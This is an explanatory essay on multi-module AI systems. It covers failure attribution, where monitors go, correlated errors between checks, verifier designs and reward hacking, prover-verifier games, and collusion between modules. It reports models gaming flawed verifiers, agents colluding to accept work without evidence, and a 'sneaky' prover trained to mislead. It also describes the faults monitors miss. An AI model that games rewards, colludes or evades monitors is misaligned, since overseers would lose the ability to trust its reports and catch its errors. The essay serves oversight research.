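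Newer models are much better at finding the error. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models to find it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method that first maps which earlier results each step used, then traces how suspected errors spread.

| Method and model | Failures | Agent correct | Step correct |
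|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple methods, GPT-4o (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, text only | 85.4% | 80.3% |

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked one film in it at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. Following the links between these steps led to step 16. The table had been correct, and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

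Scores on Who&When Pro are high in large part because of the benchmark itself, which uses deliberately inserted errors. GLM-5.2 found 69.7% of the faulty steps there just by reading the whole log, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. Other results vary just as widely between benchmarks. *ReCast* (2026) ranked the right step first in 84% of cases on one benchmark, but in only 36% and 27% on the two parts of another.

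Some models may also contain more information about the error than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a seven-billion-parameter model. On the short logs, the classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. However, the classifier was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, so it may have learned where errors usually occur.

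A developer deciding what to repair may not need every verdict to be right. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts were unreliable, but adding them up over many failures of one system correctly identified the agent that failed most often.

Once the developer has identified the faulty module, the possible fixes depend on how the modules are coupled. If they have separate weights, retraining the faulty one doesn't change the others' weights, though modules that had adapted to its old behaviour may now do worse. If a generator and verifier share weights and the verifier is at fault, the developer knows which prompt or training examples to change, but any update to the weights will change the generator too. In a system like Kimi K2.5, where a subagent's mistake lowers the orchestrator's reward, training can only teach the orchestrator to work around the subagent.

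## Where to place monitors, and when a module can check another

Developers also monitor systems while they run, to catch faults before they do harm. A monitor can be a person, a program or another model. If the system counts as one agent, the natural place for the monitor is the outer boundary, where final actions leave the system. If it counts as several, it also has internal boundaries, so developers can monitor the messages between modules too and let one module check another.

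### The outer boundary and the messages inside

In a system that pays a company's invoices, the planner reads each invoice and writes an instruction, and the executor makes the payment. A monitor at the outer boundary compares every payment with the company's records before the bank receives it. The advantage of this position is that the monitor checks every payment, however many agents the system contains and whatever they send each other.

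The outer monitor misses faults that can't be seen in a single action. If the planner enters one invoice twice under different references, both payments may look normal. The monitor also misses faults in outputs it can't judge, such as a subtle gap in a long proof, and information hidden in ordinary-looking outputs, such as the maps CycleGAN produced. A correct result can also hide a bad procedure. In the peer-checking game, about 87% of the work was correct, so a monitor that only compared verdicts with the facts would have approved most of the acceptances that agents gave without evidence. The program that Luo and colleagues used caught these acceptances because it examined the messages.

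A monitor on the planner's instructions could catch the duplicate entry before the executor acts, and would show which module was at fault. But this works only if the messages are readable and mean what they appear to mean. Some modules exchange activations instead of text. Even where a blocked gradient gives the messages a fixed meaning, as in FeUdal Networks, someone still has to work out the meaning. An internal monitor also misses faults that arise after the last message, for example when the executor receives a correct instruction and pays the wrong account. If the modules share parameters, training one can change the other without any message for a monitor to read.

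Internal monitoring also produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless item, independently of the others. If it examines only final actions, one harmless action in a hundred raises an alarm. If it instead reads the 50 messages that precede each action, the chance of at least one false alarm per action is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The developers then have to make the monitor less sensitive or pay people to review the alarms.

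These arguments are about what each monitor has access to. Developers would have to insert known faults into a particular system to measure how many each monitor catches. Using both placements is safer than using either alone, but a second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first.

### When two checks miss the same fault

Suppose the first check misses a fault with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both miss as

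p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If both checks have the same miss rate p, the formula reduces to

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a miss rate of 10% each, it gives the following.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
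| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate the risk that both checks miss a fault by a factor of 5.5. That risk still can never exceed the lower of the two miss rates, so a second check that can only add rejections never lets more faults through.

Accuracy matters as well as independence. If the correlation is 0.5, halving it reduces the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 3.25%, while halving both miss rates instead reduces it to about 2.6%.

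The formula also applies to a generator and its verifier, if p₁ is the chance that the generator gets a task wrong and p₂ is the chance that the verifier would fail on that task. Gorbett and colleagues measured a simpler case, in which two models judge the same fixed claims. They suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

### Programs that separate teams wrote

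N-version programming, a software engineering method that long predates language models, relies on programs failing independently. Separate teams write programs from one specification, all the programs run, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 random tests.

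The programs then ran on a million further tests. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 tests with multiple failures.

The common faults involved versions from both universities, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people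 make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still greatly reduced failures. On average, a single program failed 387 tests and a majority vote of three failed 131. For 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios, the vote never failed.

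The benefit is smaller when the programs have a common source. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. A generator and verifier with shared weights are closer to the same-model case.

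### Errors that language models share

Language models make similar mistakes on other tasks too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

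In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the correct ones. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. If that pattern continues, automated checks will become less independent just as people find it harder to spot the errors themselves.

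Adding more judges does not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · 0.391)

Nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and no number of judges at that correlation would exceed 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of the items. People often disagree about these sentences, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings. But a task in which judges chose the better of two responses gave a similar result, the equivalent of 2.0 votes.

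Pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models in a large panel fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that they do so by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions. Voting cannot correct these failures, because no model in the panel has the right answer.

#### Different families and internal readings

A common precaution is to take the verifier from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families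 (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a verifier should therefore measure its error rate before considering which family it comes from.

In the same experiments, using probes on the model's activations as an internal monitor, instead of relying on written verdicts, reduced the rate of shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%. The whole improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

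Analysts can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge two opposite claims separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. The method can't detect the error when two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts are consistent. It therefore gives a lower bound on the rate of shared error, and a model that has learned to answer such pairs consistently can bring that bound close to zero while still being wrong.

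The models in these studies were not trained together as generator and verifier. Joint training could make the two models' errors more alike, especially if they share weights, or less alike if the verifier earns reward for finding the generator's mistakes. Developers have several ways to keep a verifier separate enough to catch those mistakes, all with drawbacks.

### A verifier that stays fixed

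The simplest way is to freeze the verifier, which prevented the collapse of self-verification described earlier. But the generator keeps learning, so it can exploit any error in the verifier's standard for as long as training lasts.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) tests an extreme case. A small language model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the others. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed the task to be exploitable, so these figures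 show how bad the problem can get but don't measure how common it is.

Moya and colleagues also prove that monitoring the training run can't reveal such errors by itself. If the verifier accepts an answer, the reward, the update and everything computed from the update are the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A monitor with the complete training record, including the model's parameters and gradients, will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases. Adding monitors inside the system doesn't solve this if they use only that record. A person who understands the task can still find the errors by using outside knowledge of what is correct.

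In the experiment, this knowledge came from audits, which revealed whether accepted answers were correct. Training then made the errors that the audits found less likely, while aiming to keep the overall acceptance rate unchanged. When the researchers audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of answers to new prompts were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter of accepted answers.

#### Weak and strong verifiers

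More realistic tasks show the same problem in a milder form. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer open questions in medicine and science. A frozen verifier compared each answer with a list of criteria and rewarded the model for each one the answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected.

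| Frozen verifier | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A typical error was to credit an answer for meeting a two-part criterion when it met only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The training reward did not reflect this decline and kept rising almost to the end.

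Even with the stronger verifier, training made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The criteria mostly rewarded completeness, so judges who used them preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original model. A more careful verifier would not correct this, because the fault is in the objective.

#### Testing a verifier before training

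Some of this damage is predictable. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They chose this task because a computer can work out exactly which features of the request mattered, so the true quality of every explanation is known. One flawed verifier checked whether an explanation cited enough features to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. After training, the verifier's score averaged 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

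Before any training, the researchers gave the verifiers pairs of prepared explanations. The flawed verifier preferred the worse explanation in 20.8% of comparisons, and its scores were too high on average. These two results and a short trial run predicted the kind of failure that followed, though the amount of damage varied between repetitions.

The error rates alone would have been misleading about which verifier did more harm. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision picked the better explanation no more often than chance, yet it did less harm. It soon gave every answer full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. The more harmful verifier was right more often, but it rewarded a fault that the model could easily produce more of.

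Training a verifier on whatever earns reward would not help. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies learned reward models and explains that a model updated this way would learn to value the exploit. Freezing the model was enough only when its earlier training had already captured the true goal. A verifier that keeps learning therefore needs labels from a better source.

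### A verifier that learns from new labels

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a verifier of this kind for mathematical proofs. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and a score, and its reward fell with the distance between its score and the experts'. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems reported in an analysis were real. After they added its judgement to the verifier's reward, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

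The generator then learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. At first, when it wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore also rewarded honest self-assessment:

R = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis)

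When the verifier scores a proof 0, the reward is 0 if the generator rated the proof as perfect, and up to 0.24 if it rated the proof as failed and explained why. A correct proof with a correct self-assessment gets a reward of 1.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labels. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure supplied all of them. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every problem it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. According to the experts' marking, the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

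The procedure needs experts' time at the start and relies increasingly on the system's own judgement afterwards. Repeated analyses catch errors that the verifier detects only sometimes. If it never detects a certain kind of error, the procedure labels proofs containing that error as correct and trains the next verifier on them. The experts' checks on the labels are the main protection against this.

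The verifier is also less separate from the generator than its name suggests. In each round, the generator started as a copy of the trained verifier. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both roles. In the final search for proofs, one model both wrote and checked them. Since the verifier's weights had the same history as the generator's, its usefulness during training came from its labels and the separate training stages.

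### Prover-verifier games

Another approach is to train the verifier against an opponent. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that it accepted. The sneaky prover finds the verifier's weaknesses, and the next round of training repairs them.

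During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier to check, as people with limited time judged them more accurately than before. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the method also produces a model that is better at misleading people, and its developers must keep that model out of use.

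Training the helpful prover to be readable also lowered its accuracy. It solved about 60% of grade-school problems, while a model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to remove it by dividing the prover's work between a solver and a translator. They train the solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. The translator rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer.

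| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the single prover may overstate the benefit, since Kim and Lee note that this prover could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, though in their samples the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

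Another limitation is that the translation may reveal little about how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, even if the steps are entirely different. A person who reads the translation is therefore checking an argument for the answer, which is enough if they only need a correct answer. For someone who wants to monitor the solver, the single prover may be better despite its lower accuracy, because the text they read comes from the model they want to monitor.

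Both versions of the game need problems with known answers so that the verifier can be told which solutions are wrong. In Kim and Lee's version, the verifier also trains on translations from all earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones, and starts from the same base model each round. It therefore adapts to the provers without inheriting their weights, but it must be retrained every round.

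### Scoring with a frozen copy

Monitors can also read a model's activations while it trains. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes on these activations to detect false statements and to reward the model for retracting or correcting them. But training a model against its monitor can teach it to conceal faults instead of avoiding them.

Several methods from 2026 therefore apply the probe to a separate model from the one being trained. *Drop the Act* (2026) aims to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. The current model writes its reasoning, then a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text without writing anything new. A fixed probe scores each step of the reasoning from the copy's activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to reward a model for writing useful training tasks. The score then depends only on the text, so changes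 in the trained model's activations can't affect it.

This is a form of frozen verifier, even though it reads activations, and it has the same weakness. If the original model misjudges some kind of text, the trained model can still learn to produce more of it. The method also belongs at the outer boundary, since the frozen copy receives only what the trained model writes, not what it computes without writing down.

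Developers can check how far a trained model has drifted from its frozen copy. *EDIT* (2026) trains models to grade exam answers, with a reward based on a frozen copy's estimate of the mark after each step of the reasoning. On 200 test answers, the trained model's estimates stayed close to the copy's. They were about twice as close as those of a model trained with the standard method. That is reassuring for this task, but the reward penalised drift from the correct mark, so other rewards might allow more drift between the models.

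The alternative is to apply an old probe to the trained model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to recognise whether a problem's answer could be derived, then trained the model and applied the same probe to its new activations. In ten runs where the model had started to bluff, the probe still scored a randomly chosen derivable problem above a randomly chosen underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But its scores had shifted. A positive score was supposed to mean "derivable", but by the end underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, and derivable ones between +22 and +27. With the original cutoff, the monitor would have passed most problems of both kinds. Developers who keep using such a probe have to reset its cutoff after training, which requires a new set of problems that they already know to be derivable or underivable.

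## The arguments for counting one agent, several, or both

The tests described so far can give different counts for the same system. An actor and a critic count as two agents in a finer causal model and as one agent in a coarser one. Hanabi players look like one optimiser because they share a reward, yet each decides using private information. Anyone writing a safety analysis must still choose between one agent and several, or justify using both counts.

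### The case for one agent

The argument for counting one agent has two premises: modules trained on a common objective behave as if they jointly pursued it, and the harm a system does comes from what the whole system pursues. If both are true, an analyst should ask what the whole system pursues and treat the modules as its parts.

The first premise is too strong. In the coordination game from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players with the same utility can settle on an outcome that a single decision-maker would never choose. Modules also share an objective less often than the phrase "trained together" suggests. A GAN's modules, for example, can have exactly opposite losses. A defender can reply that behaviour matters rather than the objective, because an actor and a critic with different losses still behave like one reward-maximiser as long as the critic stays accurate. This is a good reply,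 but it changes the premise, because whether the modules behave like one agent must then be tested in each system and can't be settled by the training objective.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a different reason to study the whole. They argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, partly because its judgements need not match those of its members. Suppose a company pays an invoice only if the invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived, and three modules vote.

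| Module | Is the invoice genuine? | Have the goods arrived? | Should the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the modules vote on the two conditions and the system then applies the company's rule, the system pays, although two of the three modules would have refused. An analyst who tested each module separately would have predicted a refusal. But an analyst who also knew the voting procedure could have worked out the payment, so the example supports analysing the modules together with the procedure that combines them, not ignoring the modules. List and Pettit accept that a group's judgements depend on its members and on how the group is organised.

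One objection to the premise about harm is that a single module can do damage alone. If the executor receives a correct instruction but pays the wrong account, the whole system's goal doesn't explain the error. Defenders of the premise can reply that some failures have no single faulty module. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, take this view in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. They argue that failures in such systems can't be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance has to target the whole system.

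Yet Reid and colleagues count every running copy of a model as a separate agent. Their position is consistent. An analyst can accept that harm comes from the whole system, and analyse it as a whole, while still counting several agents in it.

### The case for several agents

The argument for counting several agents is that the modules have different losses and different information, and that people can inspect them one at a time, replace them and set them against each other. On this view, a safety analysis should examine each module and use some of them to check others.

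Different losses are weak grounds for counting separate agents. A developer can add two roles' losses together in the code, and a theorist can describe an ordinary network with one loss as a game between its layers. Different information is better evidence. If a planner module misreads an invoice that the executor module never receives, the executor can't correct the mistake, however the developer writes the losses. This difference disappears only if the modules can share all their information freely.

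The claim that people can replace modules also needs qualification, because modules from one training run may fail with partners from another. Defenders of the argument can correctly reply that developers can train for compatibility, but replaceability is then a design goal, and someone has to measure whether the system meets it.

#### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, has given the fullest defence of setting AI systems against each other. He made the case in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and again in 2022 and in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that collusion among several highly capable AI systems depends on conditions that designers control. His argument is a reply to the belief that such systems would inevitably collude, which would make any checks between them worthless.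 The last column of the table below applies his conditions to a generator and verifier that share weights.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Generator and verifier with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | There are few | There are many | Two |
| Effect of a refusal to join | Partial collusion is enough | One refusal defeats it | One refusal by the verifier defeats it |
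| Histories and objectives | They are similar | They are diverse or opposed | Same history, sometimes different rewards |
| Communication | Any pair can communicate freely | Information passes through a few narrow channels | The verifier reads whatever the generator writes |
| Decisions | They repeat, and others can observe them | Each is made once, with little to observe | They repeat throughout training |
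| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone has it and knows the others do | The actors don't share it | Both roles draw on the same weights |

Drexler recommends an arrangement in which competing models propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out small steps, while other systems monitor budgets, milestones and legal compliance and report to people. The models stay fixed and handle each problem without memory of earlier ones. The peer-checking experiments give some support to removing memory, since erasing the agents' memories after the reward had stopped ended their collusion.

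Critics reply that if twenty very capable systems would all gain by cooperating, they may find a way to do so that no designer thought of. They might not even need to exchange messages if each can predict how the others reason. But Drexler claims that suitable designs can prevent collusion, so one design that fails doesn't refute him. It is still hard for a developer to know whether a particular design is suitable, and nobody can yet test this on systems far more capable than their designers.

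Another reply is that Drexler's argument relies on diversity, which is limited in practice. A handful of companies produce the leading models, those models learn from much of the same text, and many products run copies of a single model. More capable models also tend to make more similar mistakes, which strengthens this objection. Using different models does not always prevent collusion either, since some of Cahyono's mixed pairs also colluded. In Drexler's favor, a single trained reviewer was enough to stop mutual acceptance in Luo and colleagues' game, which fits his point about one refusal.

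A more basic problem is that Drexler assumes actors would have to coordinate for themselves, and most of his conditions work by depriving them of the means. Joint training can coordinate modules for them, as it did for CycleGAN's generators. Drexler's case is therefore strongest for models that separate teams have trained, frozen and connected through narrow channels. It is much weaker for modules from one training run, where the table shows that most of the conditions count against it.

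### The case for both counts

The remaining position is that the number of agents depends on the question being asked. Its first premise is that an analyst can correctly draw an agent's boundary in several places.

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent, even though they are part of the robot. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Sutton and Barto add that one robot may contain several agents, with one agent making high-level decisions that form part of the situation a lower-level agent faces.

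In their framework, choosing the states, actions and rewards for a task also fixes the agent's boundary. In one of their exercises, a driver's actions could be defined as muscle movements, turns of the steering wheel, the forces the tyres exert on the road, or choices of where to go. Students have to decide whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

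Despite this openness, the rule about control is useful for safety. Sutton and Barto always place the reward computation outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This condition fails when a generator and a verifier share weights and the verifier's verdict is the reward, because an update can then change how the reward is computed. Dash and colleagues' verifier, which came to approve nearly everything, is an example. Drawing the verifier outside the agent in a diagram has no effect on training unless something enforces the separation, such as frozen weights or labels from another source.

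Abel and colleagues extend the argument beyond the boundary. They break agency down into four properties and argue that each depends on a prior choice by the observer:

- The agent must have a boundary. If the policy is a neural network, the agent could include every layer and the random number generator, or only the last few layers. Even which policy is optimal can depend on this.
- It must be the source of its actions, and whether it is depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model.
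- It must have a goal. Since a constant reward fits any behaviour, the observer needs some further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
- It must adapt. A fixed rule that picks a different action in each situation is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not if only a change in the rule counts.

The second premise is that different questions call for different choices. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose, but they mention one candidate, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance means predicting a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it, rather than from its physical properties or its design. Dennett considers the stance justified where it is useful.

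One approach to counting agents among modules is to choose whichever count best predicts the system's behaviour, so the right count for an actor and a critic changes once someone plans to freeze the critic. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) suggests another approach, drawing boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable. A narrow channel or a stop-gradient between two modules would then be a reason to draw a boundary between them.

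#### Whether a relative count is an objective one

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that treating agency as frame-dependent makes it a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. The paper instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. This necessary condition could rule out some modules as agents, but it wouldn't settle whether two modules that meet it are one agent or two.

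One answer to the objection is that a relative quantity can still be a matter of fact. A seated passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both figures are facts. Likewise, once an analyst has fixed the variables and interventions, there is a definite answer to whether modelling the modules as one agent predicts their behaviour. However, the comparison goes a little further than Abel and colleagues do. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, and the study of agency lacks the exact rules that physics has for converting between frames.

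#### Whether analysts can pick the convenient count

A relative count also lets developers choose whichever number suits them, and this objection matters more for safety. A developer could count two agents when claiming that a second agent checks every answer, but one agent when asked whether the two colluded.

The best reply is to hold the developer to what each count implies. If the verifier counts as a separate check, it should reject faults that the generator produces. A developer who multiplies the two modules' miss rates has assumed that their errors are independent, and should have to show that they are. If the pair counts as one agent, a single stated goal should predict what the pair does when someone else changes the environment. If a count fails its test, the developer shouldn't use it to answer the question it was chosen for, even if it is convenient.

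An analyst can also work through the problem under both counts. The choice of count matters only if the conclusions differ, and then the analyst has to defend it with evidence about the system. This still leaves some discretion, because somebody has to choose the question, and a developer may ask only questions whose answers suit it. That is a reason for users or regulators to set some of the questions, but not for imposing a single count, which would give wrong answers to some of them.

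### Five hard cases

A network might have two output heads, one that recommends a drug dose and one that flags patients for whom the dose may be wrong. Both use the same lower layers. If those layers confuse two illnesses, the first head may recommend the wrong dose and the second may fail to flag it for the same reason. Anyone who counts the heads as two agents may therefore assume the system has a check that it largely lacks.

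Counting one agent is also misleading because it suggests that both heads serve the same goal. Training rewards the second head for predicting errors and gives it no incentive to hide them as long as its flags don't affect the first head's reward. If flagged doses start to earn less reward, updates to the shared layers could reduce the flags instead of the errors. The shared layers help predict which mistakes the heads will both make, but predicting their incentives also requires looking at their separate losses.

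Reid and colleagues count two copies of one language model with different prompts as two agents, because each running copy has its own context. That count is right for questions about access, since one copy may be able to make payments while the other only reads invoices, and a false instruction hidden in one copy's documents hasn't necessarily reached the other. But Reid and colleagues also point out that a flaw in the model is present in every copy, unlike in a workforce of independently minded employees, so getting a second opinion from a copy is closer to asking the same source twice.

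An orchestrator with frozen subagents, as in Kimi K2.5, is one agent for training purposes. The subagents don't adapt, and the orchestrator can't rewrite them, so Sutton and Barto's rule puts them in the environment. In deployment, it matters that each subagent can plan, use tools and respond to the results, and that a malicious web page could mislead one of them while the orchestrator works normally. An analyst who still counted one agent would treat the misled subagent as part of the environment and might never ask what it has permission to do. The subagents also began as earlier versions of the orchestrator's policy, so the orchestrator may be a poor judge of their mistakes.

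When developers discard the critic before deployment, only the actor is left to monitor, which seems to favour counting one agent. But the actor's habits still reflect the critic's errors. If the critic overestimated the value of driving close to the car in front, the actor may keep doing so after the critic is gone. Explaining that behaviour requires both modules, which is a practical reason to save the critic along with the training records. If a developer later retrains the actor with a new critic, the two form a new pair, and evidence about the old pair may not apply to it.

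The hardest case is a pair of modules, such as a generator and a verifier, that separate teams trained and someone later fine-tuned together. They begin as two agents by almost any standard, and there is no training step at which they become one. The developer can measure how far they have moved from that starting point by keeping frozen copies of both from before the fine-tuning and testing all four combinations of old and new modules on known faults. If the new verifier accepts faults from the new generator that the old verifier rejects, fine-tuning has weakened the check. If the new generator does well only with the new verifier, the two have developed a convention that the old verifier doesn't share. Either change can happen without the other. Luo and colleagues paired trained and untrained agents in the same way. Neither the one-agent nor the several-agent position predicts the outcome,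 so a developer who had committed to either in advance would have no reason to run the test.

### How official documents count agents

Regulators have mostly avoided these cases because their purposes for counting are different. The European Commission says in its answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that "AI agent" has no legal definition. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, and its rules for both apply to agents too.

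Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when a company builds an agent on another firm's model, the law regulates two things, the model and the system, and the two firms may have different obligations. This count divides responsibility between the companies and does not depend on how many goals the software pursues. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than by classifying its architecture.

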